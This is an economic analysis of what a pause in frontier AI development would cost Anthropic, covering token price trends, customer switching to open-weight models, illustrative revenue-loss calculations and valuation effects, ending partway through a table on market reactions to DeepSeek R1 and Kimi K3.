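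Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of competition from that of falling costs, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They used the fall in open-weight prices to measure falling costs, since hosts of those models have little margin to give up, and attributed any faster fall in the wider market to competition. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price of reaching a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones, so competition accounted for a factor of only about 1.15. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the falls were 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold, so competition accounted for a factor of about 2.5. Better algorithms contributed a factor of about three on both tests, and cheaper hardware about 1.4.

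The margins of error are wide enough that competition might have had no separate effect. The method may also understate the effect of competition, because developers could have kept more of their savings from better algorithms if rivals hadn't passed their own savings on to customers. The data end before the price cuts of 2026.

Most of the 2026 price cuts could have happened without open-weight models, since closed rivals were also competing on price and costs were falling. If one developer paused alone, closed rivals would probably be the first to take its lead and the first to push its prices down. But if all the leading closed developers paused together, none could pressure the others by releasing a better model, and open-weight models would become the main force pushing prices down.

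### Price per token and price per task

Customers pay for tokens, but they care about the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the task takes. Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 tokens 20% below those of Opus 5, but the cost of a task fell by about 40%, which implies that the newer model also needed about a quarter fewer tokens. Models that reason at greater length can raise the cost of a task because they use many more tokens.

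Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by their price, then estimated how this cost changed over time for models with the same score. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score generally fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because each improvement took far more computing.

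Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks, to calculate how the price of a token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The fall was slower when Zhu excluded benchmarks that showed signs that developers had trained models on the test questions. The price stopped falling between January and July 2026, though that was before Anthropic's September cut.

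Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. An earlier version of the study reported a result for tasks, but Zhu withdrew it because the data could not support it. Zhu had token counts per task only from July or August 2026 and had to assume that they applied to every earlier month. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models behind their estimate, too few to confirm or refute it.

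The studies differ partly because they measure different things. Zhu's main index covers everything on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues, like Emberson and Roodman, follow the cheapest way to reach a given score. Results also depend heavily on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 1.7-fold a year for the weakest models and 31-fold for the strongest. Zhu found a similar rate to theirs for weak models when tracking the cheapest model above a fairly modest level of capability, whose price fell about 1.6-fold a year.

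A leading developer that paused would be selling one of the strongest models, so the faster estimates better indicate how quickly others could match its performance at a lower price. These estimates may still overstate the pressure on its prices, because they track the cheapest model with a given benchmark score, and many customers would not trust that model with their own work.

Zhu also found that the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement in value came from new models that were more capable at similar prices, as Opus 5 was. A paused developer would have to cut the price of a model it already sold, as OpenAI did with Luna, and accept a lower margin unless its costs had also fallen.

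A lower price may not reduce revenue if customers use the model more. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI as long as usage kept growing at its current pace, TechCentral.ie reports. Usage would have to grow tenfold to offset a cut of that size. A paused developer would face the same price cuts as other developers, but it might get less of the growth in usage, because some of the new demand would be for work that only newer models could do.

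## How many customers would switch, and to whom

When a cheaper model becomes nearly as good, most customers of a closed developer move some of their work and keep paying the developer for the rest. Few leave altogether. Customers moved surprisingly little of their work in 2025. In 2026, customers on some platforms moved most of their tokens, but until the autumn they moved only a small part of their spending.

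### Buyers mostly stayed put in 2025

The best early evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. The data include the model and cost of each request, but not what the customer wrote.

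A comparison of customers' use of each model with its average price per token showed almost no relation. A 10% lower price went with only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Claude Sonnet 4, at $1.94 per million tokens, handled more text than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 15 cents, while a small Qwen model at 5 cents had hardly any use.

The comparison was between different models, and the expensive ones were usually better, so the result mainly shows that customers would pay for quality, not that Anthropic could have doubled its price and kept its customers. A pause puts that advantage in quality at risk. Demirer and colleagues, whose work Björkegren summarises, found that the shares of open-weight and closed models in one marketplace moved with their relative prices and capabilities. Aubakirova and colleagues also had a commercial interest in the subject. They work for OpenRouter, a marketplace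 that benefits if customers believe they need many models, and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examined whether customers chose open-weight models when they were cheaper and just as good, using benchmark scores and OpenRouter's price and usage data from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue, although open-weight models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Some closed models cost more and performed worse than open-weight ones. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

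Nagle and Yue then estimated what customers could have saved. For each week from June to August, they identified closed models that an open-weight model beat on both price and test scores, and calculated that customers would have saved about 70% of all spending on OpenRouter if every user had switched. Applying that percentage to the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025, gave $24.8 billion a year. Their market estimate extrapolates from a survey by Menlo Ventures, another investor in OpenRouter, and other assumptions gave anything from $20 billion to $48 billion. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so these figures assume the other 99% behaves the same way.

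Accounts of Nagle and Yue's study differ on how much cheaper the open-weight models were. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, writes that closed models cost about six times as much, but gives prices of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, which are eight times apart. The sixfold ratio comes from the study's weekly comparisons, in which the open-weight price was about 16% of the closed one. The eightfold ratio comes from its average prices for the whole summer, and MIT Sloan's summary reports it as an 87% difference. Neither ratio compares models of equal quality, because both depend on which models customers used.

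Customers didn't choose models only on price and test scores. If they had, closed developers would have lost at least $25 billion a year. This is reassuring for a developer considering a pause if switching costs or habit kept customers where they were, but less so if closed models were better in ways that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, because rivals could catch up on those too. Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations.

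### Tokens moved faster than money in 2026

Vercel, which helps developers build and run web applications, operates AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. Open-weight models handled 7% of its tokens in December 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Hungarian news site Infostart. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* gives 13% for April 2026 and 56% for August, though Vercel first reported 11% for April. Anthropic still received 64% of all spending on the gateway in August, and its share had been at least 61% every month since December.

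The table compares open-weight models' share of tokens with their share of spending. The June figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and the September ones from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. The last column is calculated from the two shares.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of an average closed token relative to an open-weight one |
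|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% | About 10 times or more |
| August | 56% | 14% | About 8 times |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% | About 8 times |

Closed models have a larger share of spending than of tokens because their tokens cost so much more. A closed developer can therefore keep most of a customer's spending while losing a lot of its business. Suppose a company pays a closed developer $800 for 100 million tokens, then moves half of them to an open-weight model at an eighth of the price. It now pays the closed developer $400 and the open-weight host $50. The closed developer still receives 89% of the customer's spending, but its revenue from that customer has halved.

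Whether Anthropic lost money in this way depends on total spending. In July, spending on the gateway rose 37% and Anthropic's share of it grew to 65.1%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026). Anthropic's sales there must have risen by nearly half in a month, even as open-weight models passed a third of all tokens. Most of the open-weight growth then was probably new work rather than work taken from Claude.

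OpenRouter's figures are similar. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of its tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. But the closed models' weekly volume almost tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, because total traffic grew nearly eightfold.

Better open-weight models are a more likely reason than price for customers moving in 2026 and not in 2025, since the price gap on OpenRouter was about eightfold in the summer of 2025 as well. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became one of OpenRouter's most-used models within two weeks of its release. Open-weight models' share of spending then rose from under 4% to 23% between June and September.

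### Why developer platforms overstate the shift

OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway make it easy to change models, so their users are unusually willing to switch. Neither platform's data cover ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, or sales through direct contracts and the large cloud companies, which bring Anthropic much of its revenue. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that even on Vercel's gateway, only about one in eight large business customers ran an open-weight model in production in June. A few heavy users can shift the token totals even when most customers don't switch.

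Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices, has broader data because it records which suppliers its roughly 70,000 customers pay. Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) looked at payments to model-serving platforms, which offer open-weight and Chinese models. In June, 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI used one of these platforms, up from 4.5% in January. Of the businesses using them in June, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. These businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times the median for all businesses that paid for AI.

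By August the share had risen to 6.4%, according to Inc. Russia, which also notes that the platforms sell access to closed models, so fewer businesses may be using open-weight ones. The figure is probably too high for American business as a whole, because Ramp's customers include many technology companies. But Ramp can't easily see a company that runs open-weight models in its own data centre or through an existing cloud account, as some of the largest companies to switch do.

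### Companies that moved their work

AT&T has described its move to open models in the most detail. Open-weight and other open models handled 20% of its AI work in May 2026 and 40% by early September, according to The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*. Infostart reports that AT&T aims for 70% within a year. Andy Markus, its chief data and AI officer, says the company is spending up to 80% less on AI than earlier in the year.

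Mint's *Why AT&T Is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* describes how AT&T built software that sends each task to the cheapest model able to do it, rather than replacing one supplier with another. Open models now do all the summarising of customer service calls and help agents find the causes of network faults. AT&T has trained some of them further on its own data, and says they then match or beat closed models on those tasks. The software can also change models in the middle of a conversation, according to TelecomTV's *AT&T unveils new open telco AI model*.

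AT&T doesn't intend to let its staff's bill for Claude and OpenAI's models grow over the next few years, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. Anthropic loses growth more than revenue from a customer like that. AT&T also buys less than its size might suggest. It uses about 45 billion tokens a day, which would cost roughly $11 million a year at the average price of 68 cents per million tokens that Ramp calculated in September. Anthropic's five largest customers spend far more than that on average, so where they send their work matters much more to Anthropic.

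The startup Lindy went further, reportedly moving all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saving several million dollars, Taboga writes. A small company that spends millions on a single supplier has a stronger reason to leave than AT&T does, and fewer departments to persuade.

Some companies choose open-weight models for control as well as price. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built an internal chat service on them and never lets customer data reach an outside closed model, Infostart reports. A closed developer is unlikely to win that work back with a better model, so a pause would not put that work at risk.

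### What keeps customers from leaving

Nagle and Yue list several obstacles to switching, and Taboga's list is similar. A pause would weaken some of these obstacles more than others.

| Switching cost | What the customer would have to give up or redo | Likely effect of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests | Prompts and quality checks written to suit one model's habits | Little change, and the customer has no new version to adapt to |
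| Tools and permissions | Coding agents such as Claude Code, already connected to company software | Little change, unless rivals' agents become clearly better |
| Stored history | Past conversations and personal settings | Grows as customers keep using the product |
| Contracts and trust | A supplier that accepts legal liability and meets rules on handling data | Little change, unless customers doubt that the developer will recover |
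| Reputation and habit | The safety of choosing a well-known supplier | Weakens as rivals lead the rankings |

Reputation matters most for new customers, who have no prompts or tools to redo. Ramp found that businesses buying AI for the first time in the summer of 2026 still chose the American model companies. A developer that paused would probably lose some new customers to closed rivals before many of its existing customers left.

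Aubakirova and colleagues found a similar difference between early and late users. About 40% of the people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 on OpenRouter in May 2025, the month of its release, were still using it five months later, a much larger share than among people who started later. They suggest that early users had found the first model able to do a particular job and built their systems around it. If so, a paused developer would keep many of the customers its last successful model had won but would win few new ones. Even so, about 60% of the early users had stopped using the model within five months, on a platform where switching is easy.

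The length of a pause affects whether switching is worthwhile. A company that spent $2 million to move to an open-weight model and then saved $500,000 a month would recover its costs in four months. If it expected the closed developer to release a better and cheaper model in two months, it would do better to wait. If the developer had announced a one-year pause, switching immediately would leave the company $4 million better off by the end of the pause. A long, public pause would therefore drive away customers who would have waited out a short or unexplained delay.

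Customers are also working to make switching easier, as AT&T has done. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume users of the company's gateway already spread their work across more than 30 models on average. These users may need to change little more than their settings to move work away from a paused developer.

### Where customers went when a leader fell behind

Some customers who stop using a model switch to another from the same developer. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* describes Claude Fable 5 as the most capable model on sale in July 2026, but the model supplied only 6% of the tokens that businesses in one Ramp sample bought from Anthropic. In August, nine out of ten teams using Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway cut back, and more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, which cost half as much per token, than to any other model. Anthropic had released Opus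 5 only weeks earlier. If it had paused all releases that summer, those teams would have had to choose between an older Claude and a rival. If it had held back only its most powerful models and kept releasing cheaper ones, it might have kept most of them.

OpenAI is the easiest destination for customers leaving Anthropic. In July, 43.5% of the businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic, 39.7% paid OpenAI, and about 56% paid for any AI at all, so at least 60% of Anthropic's customers there were also paying OpenAI. These businesses could move work between the two without approving a new supplier, and neither company's customer count would change. Customer counts are therefore a poor early sign of trouble. Anthropic's was still rising in July, even though its sales growth slowed sharply that quarter.

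Customers responded within days when OpenAI offered a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, at the same price. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Astra reached Vercel's gateway two days later. Over their first 12 days, Astra accounted for 7.7% of spending through the gateway and Fable 5.1 for 3.7%.

Vercel's November report shows a much larger change. Anthropic's share of gateway spending had halved since December, to about 32%, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9% to 15%, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Since Anthropic still had 64% in August, almost all of the fall must have happened in the next two months, unless Vercel changed how it counts. OpenAI's gain accounts for only about a fifth of Anthropic's loss. Open-weight models probably took a good part of the rest, since their share of spending was rising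 in September. Growing sales of image and video models, where OpenAI and ByteDance led, may also account for some of the rest.

This is the best evidence that open-weight models can take a leader's share of spending as well as its share of tokens. But Anthropic's total run rate was still growing in October, so either its other customers did not shift their spending in the same way, or growth in their spending outweighed the loss.

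The same report found that a typical model's use peaks within four weeks of its release and that models have a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026). Within a month of a model's peak, three-quarters of the teams using it had moved to another. Clubic reports that six in ten of those teams also changed developer. These teams could choose new models from any developer, including their current one. If that developer had released nothing, some of the four in ten that stayed with it would probably have left too, though others might have kept using the old model.

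Google's experience suggests that customers move cheap, high-volume work fastest. Google had led the gateway in tokens, while Anthropic led in spending. Vercel reports that Google's share of tokens fell from 24.0% to 10.7% between June and July, and that DeepSeek overtook it. A paused developer with many customers of that kind could lose them within weeks. Anthropic, whose tokens cost on average about 4.4 times as much as everyone else's, had fewer such customers.

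Open-weight suppliers may also struggle to take in a large developer's customers all at once. After releasing Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all, according to Taboga. Few other companies could have served K3 instead, because the model is so large. OpenAI or Google might be better able to take customers leaving a paused leader in a hurry.

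## How much revenue a pause would cost: an estimate

Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 are a reasonable base for estimating what a pause would cost. In October, people familiar with the company put them at $16.8 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. Financial Express reports that the amended filing gives $16.96 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month.

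The illustrative calculations below start from that monthly figure and are not a forecast by Anthropic or its bankers. They cover pauses of six weeks, six months and a year in which Anthropic releases no better model but keeps selling its existing ones. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic has already put off the initial training of a new model by more than a month, which is close to the six-week case.

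A pause could cost Anthropic money by letting rivals take some of its existing sales, or by delaying or preventing future sales. The estimates for these two losses differ greatly.

### Erosion of present sales

Suppose that half of Anthropic's revenue is contestable, and that this half falls by 50% when open-weight models catch up. Anthropic would then be losing a quarter of its revenue, or about $1.4 billion a month. Suppose also that the loss builds up evenly over four months, which is the average open-weight lag according to Epoch AI.

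Anthropic could lose half its contestable revenue without losing half its customers, because the discounts needed to keep customers also reduce revenue. In the earlier example of a software company buying coding tasks, the most the company would pay fell by 40% once the open-weight model had caught up. If customers accounting for one-sixth of contestable revenue left and the rest needed a 40% discount, Anthropic would lose half of that revenue.

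For a pause longer than the lag, the sum is:

Loss = monthly sales × contestable share × share of value lost × (length of pause − half the lag)

For a one-year pause, the estimate is $5.65 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 × (12 − 2), or about $14.1 billion. If the pause is shorter than the lag, open-weight models never fully catch up, and the term in brackets changes to the square of the pause's length divided by twice the lag. For a six-week pause, that is 1.5² ÷ 8, or 0.28 months of loss at the full rate.

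| Length of pause | Sales at the third-quarter pace | Sales lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $8.5 billion | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| Six months | $33.9 billion | $5.7 billion | 17% |
| One year | $67.8 billion | $14.1 billion | 21% |

The six-week loss is small even compared with other sales that Anthropic expects to give up. The Indian Express reports that the company estimates 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and Anthropic expects the proportion to shrink as it enforces the rules better.

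These figures are probably too low. They assume that Anthropic's sales would have stayed flat without a pause, but sales haven't been flat in any quarter of 2026. They also exclude revenue lost after the pause ends, although customers would not all return that day. Each further month of losses at the full rate would cost another $1.4 billion.

The cost of a short pause also depends on its timing. The table assumes that the pause begins when Anthropic's best model is new and has its full lead. But if Anthropic normally replaced that model every four months, a six-week delay would reduce revenue at the end of the cycle, when open-weight models had already caught up. Six weeks at the full rate of loss would cost $2.1 billion, five times the figure in the table.

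Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway halved, which is some evidence that a pause could cost more than a quarter of sales, though sales needn't fall as much as share when total spending is growing.

### Growth that arrives late

Now suppose that sales stay flat during the pause and then grow as they would have done, so that all of Anthropic's later growth is delayed by the length of the pause. If sales would have grown by 45% a quarter, roughly the rate in the third quarter, a six-month pause would put Anthropic two quarters behind. Its revenue on any later date would be 1 ÷ 1.45², or 48%, of what it would have been without the pause. The table gives the shortfall for this growth rate and two slower ones.

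| Growth without a pause | Six-week pause | Six-month pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% a quarter | 17% | 52% | 77% |
| 20% a quarter | 9% | 31% | 52% |
| 8% a quarter | 4% | 14% | 26% |

The 20% rate is about how much Anthropic's revenue would grow in the fourth quarter if its run rate stayed at October's $81 billion. The 8% rate comes from a forecast by Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale. Goldman expects annual revenue of about $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029 and more than $600 billion in 2030, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion* (2026). The rise from 2029 to 2030 is about 36%, or 8% a quarter. Goldman has reason to be optimistic because it is selling the shares, but even it doesn't expect growth of 45% a quarter to last.

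If Anthropic's revenue grew 45% a quarter, it would total about $187 billion in the year to September 2027. If a one-year pause kept revenue flat, the total would be $68 billion, so the pause would cost $119 billion in that year alone. With growth of 20% a quarter, the loss would be $41 billion.

Goldman's forecast implies Anthropic sales of about $19 billion in the last quarter of 2026, or $75 billion a year. If Anthropic paused throughout 2027 and its sales stayed at that level, it would earn $61 billion less than Goldman expects for the year. By the end of 2030 the total shortfall would be about $525 billion, because the pause would add a flat $75 billion year and delay Anthropic's $600 billion year from 2030 to 2031.

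These estimates are probably too high, mainly because they assume all growth stops without new models. Anthropic's sales over the past 12 months were about 13 times those of the year before, and a typical group of existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. If both figures cover the same kinds of customer, roughly two-thirds of current sales come from companies that were already buying Claude a year ago. Those companies could keep extending Claude to more staff and tasks even if the model stayed the same, partly by using chips freed from training.

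Growth might also have slowed without a pause. Jung In Yun, chief executive of Fibonacci Asset Management, told Business Standard that prices could fall further as competition intensifies, so that "even strong usage growth may not translate into equally strong revenue growth". Understanding AI has suggested that demand is close to saturation. If either is right, part of the growth in the table would never have happened, so a pause could not have cost the developer that revenue.

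The delay could also be shorter than the pause if Anthropic withheld only a finished model and continued its research. But if rivals signed up its customers in the meantime, some of the delayed growth would be permanently lost.

### A middle estimate

Suppose Anthropic's sales would have grown by 20% a quarter without a pause, half of that growth depends on new models, and present sales erode as described above. With a pause, sales would then grow by 10% a quarter before erosion. Over a year, Anthropic would lose about $23 billion in sales from the slower growth and about $18 billion more from erosion.

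These losses total $41 billion, or 38% of what Anthropic would have earned. The loss is the same as if sales stayed flat, because continued growth almost exactly offsets the erosion. Anthropic would still sell about $17 billion a quarter throughout the year. A six-month pause would cost about $12 billion, or 27%.

The estimated loss depends heavily on how fast Anthropic would otherwise have grown. With growth of 8% a quarter, half of it still dependent on new models, the one-year loss is $23 billion, or 28%. With growth of 45% a quarter, the loss is $97 billion, or 52%.

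### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows how the erosion estimate changes when one assumption is varied at a time. The contestable share and the share of value lost have identical effects because the formula multiplies them.

| Assumption changed | Six-week pause | Six-month pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.4 billion | $5.7 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Contestable share or value lost is 25% | $0.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $7.1 billion |
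| Contestable share or value lost is 75% | $0.6 billion | $8.5 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Lag is two months | $0.8 billion | $7.1 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Lag is eight months | $0.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $11.3 billion |

Halving the lag doubles the loss from a short pause but hardly changes the loss from a one-year pause, since open-weight models would catch up well before the end whether they needed two months or four. The loss from a one-year pause depends mainly on how much of the revenue is contestable and how much of the value of that revenue Anthropic would lose.

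The contestable share is the harder of the two to estimate. On paper, nearly all of Anthropic's revenue is exposed. In June it had $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, which is about a sixth of a year's sales at the third-quarter pace, and some of it will be delivered in later years. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

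PitchBook emphasizes switching costs, which implies a much smaller share. It adds that companies have built Claude Code into their compliance rules, and that open-weight models don't offer the support that keeps the largest customers loyal. If PitchBook is right, the contestable share might be closer to a quarter, and a one-year pause would cost about $7 billion in present sales.

For short pauses, a single customer could matter more than any of these averages. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied 21% of its revenue in the third quarter, down from 36% in the first, according to The Indian Express. They therefore paid about $3.6 billion that quarter, an average of nearly $240 million a month each. If one of them left at the start of a six-week pause, Anthropic would lose about $360 million, almost as much as the erosion estimate for all its customers together.

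### Pausing alone and pausing together

The erosion estimate includes only open-weight rivals, so it applies to a pause by all the leading closed developers together. If Anthropic paused alone, closed rivals would probably overtake it within weeks, and many of its customers already pay OpenAI.

For a lone pause, the table below shortens the lag to six weeks and raises the contestable share to 75%. Both changes are guesses, though six weeks is in line with how quickly closed developers overtook one another in early 2026. The last row doubles open-weight developers' lag to eight months, in case they would slow down without newer closed models to learn from.

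| Who pauses | Six weeks | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | $1.6 billion (19%) | $11.1 billion (33%) | $23.8 billion (35%) |
| All leading closed developers | $0.4 billion (5%) | $5.7 billion (17%) | $14.1 billion (21%) |
| All leading closed developers, and open-weight progress slows | $0.2 billion (2%) | $3.2 billion (9%) | $11.3 billion (17%) |

Compared with pausing alone, a joint pause would cut Anthropic's loss by three-quarters over six weeks but by only about 40% over a year. The benefit shrinks because open-weight models eventually catch up in either case.

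The table leaves out that open-weight models would overtake the closed ones in a long joint pause. In the software company example, the highest price the closed developer could charge fell by 77% once the open-weight model was both better and a third cheaper. If the share of value lost on contestable sales rose from half at the end of the fourth month to three-quarters by the end of the year, the one-year loss from a joint pause would be about $17 billion instead of $14 billion.

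The difference between pausing alone and pausing jointly is probably larger for growth than for present sales. When one developer pauses alone, customers take new and harder work to a rival with a better model and may build their software around that model, so the developer could lose some of its growth permanently. When all the closed developers pause, much of that work has to wait because no model can yet do it. The developers could expect to compete for it on similar terms once they resumed, so their growth looks more delayed than lost.

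In a proposal for slowing frontier development, Anthropic itself argued that a laboratory that halted while its competitors advanced would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai.

An agreement between only the two largest companies would not get most of the benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the frontier market, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook GPT-5.2 Pro within ten weeks, so if the two companies paused without Google, both would soon lose customers.

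The same loss would also look smaller under OpenAI's accounting method than under Anthropic's. Epoch AI notes that when customers buy through a cloud company, OpenAI books only the part it receives, while Anthropic books the full sale. If the cloud companies keep about a third of the 48% of Anthropic's sales that pass through them, Anthropic's revenue would be about 16% lower under OpenAI's method. The $14.1 billion loss would become $11.9 billion, though Anthropic would receive the same amount of money either way.

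### Published estimates

Few people have published an estimate of what a pause would cost. In a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asks how much of AI's benefit the world would lose for each unit of time that developers stopped or slowed frontier training, and reports not having seen any great analysis of the question.

The fullest estimate is Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post by an investor worried about AI shares. It models a two-year pause starting in 2028, in which an international agency limits the largest data centres, slowing progress in AI capabilities fivefold. Open-weight developers face the same limits, so the scenario leaves out the competition that drives the erosion estimate, and nearly all of the loss comes from missed growth.

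The revenue figures cover the fast-growing part of the whole AI industry, including chips and data centres as well as models.

| Year | Revenue without a pause | Revenue with a pause | Shortfall | Shortfall if revenue stayed flat at the 2027 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $1.52 trillion | $911 billion | 40% | 39% |
| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion | 50% | 62% |

The last column, which is not from the blog post, applies the simple delay described above to the author's forecast without a pause. The results almost match the author's forecast with a pause in the first year. In the second, Bayesian Investor expects revenue to grow by a third even with the limits still in force, which supports the view that a pure delay overstates the cost of a long pause. The shortfall nonetheless widens to 57% in 2030, after the pause has ended, because the author assumes that regulation would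 then hold progress to half its unrestricted rate.

The 40% shortfall in the first year is also close to the 38% in the middle estimate for Anthropic, but this is weak confirmation because both calculations assume, without good evidence, that about half of AI's near-term value or growth depends on new training. The blog post calls its assumptions "fairly arbitrary". Its scenario without a pause also has the industry growing by 63% a year (about 13% a quarter), much more slowly than Anthropic grew in 2026.

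Other figures in circulation concern the company's valuation, not its revenue. The loss figures in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional news story on LessWrong, are invented. In the comments, Thomas Kwa sketched a pause he thought more realistic and guessed that Anthropic might lose about $2 billion of valuation a day. Over six weeks that would be $84 billion, some 200 times the lost sales in the erosion estimate, so the company's valuation could fall a long way while its sales barely changed.

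## How open-weight releases have moved the valuations of AI companies

A company's valuation is the total price investors put on its shares, and it depends on the profits they expect over many years. Even a six-week pause could therefore cut Anthropic's valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars if it lowered the profits investors expect in the 2030s.

### Why a valuation can fall further than revenue

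Investors pay less than a dollar today for a dollar of future profit, because they have to wait for it and it may never arrive. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which they mark it down. At 12%, a plausible rate for a risky company, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 32 cents now. The company's value is the sum of all its marked-down future profits.

Most of Anthropic's market value depends on earnings far in the future. In late November 2026 its shares traded at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Nvidia, the chipmaker, was worth about $3.6 trillion that month, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That is roughly 11 times Nvidia's annual sales at the rate it was selling that spring.

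Anthropic's first price range implied a valuation of $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If a company valued at $1.3 trillion met Goldman Sachs's revenue forecast for Anthropic and kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, its profits from 2027 to 2030 would be worth about $250 billion today at a 12% discount rate. This assumes revenue of about $245 billion in 2028, a year for which the forecast above gives no figure. More than $1 trillion of the valuation would depend on what happened after 2030.

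If this company pauses for six weeks, about an eighth of a year, and all its future profits arrive six weeks late but otherwise unchanged, its value falls by 1.4%, or about $18 billion, at a discount rate of 12% a year. If the pause instead gives rivals a lasting foothold that lowers the company's profits by one-fifth in every later year, it loses one-fifth of its value, or $260 billion.

| What investors come to expect | Fall in value | Loss on $1.3 trillion |
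|---|---|---|
| All profits six weeks late | 1.4% | $18 billion |
| All profits six months late | 5.5% | $72 billion |
| All profits one year late | 10.7% | $139 billion |
| Profits 5% lower for good | 5% | $65 billion |
| Profits 20% lower for good | 20% | $260 billion |

The cost of a short pause therefore depends much more on whether investors think it does permanent damage than on the delay itself. If investors saw a 7% chance that a six-week pause would lead to the one-fifth cut, that risk would cost the developer as much as the delay. Thomas Kwa's guess of an $84 billion loss over six weeks is equivalent to a lasting cut in profits of about 6.5%. The delay figures are a little low because they assume that costs would be postponed too, but a developer would still have to make its contracted payments for chips.

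Profits can fall by a fifth without anything like the same fall in sales. A company that keeps 25 cents of each dollar as profit, and then has to cut its prices by 5% while its costs stay the same, keeps only 20 cents. Slower growth has a similar effect. If profits grow at a steady rate forever, the value of a company is:

Value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With a 12% discount rate and 8% growth, a company is worth 25 times next year's profit. With 7% growth it is worth 20 times, a fifth less, although next year's sales would be only about 1% lower. No company grows by 8% a year forever, so this constant-growth formula exaggerates the effect, but it explains why investors react so strongly to small changes in growth.

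### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese releases show how investors have reacted to strong open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared closing share prices on the first and last days of a short window around each event. R1 came out on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between Friday 24 and Monday 27 January, after outsiders had analysed the model and reported how many people were using it. Investors reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately.

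| Company or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
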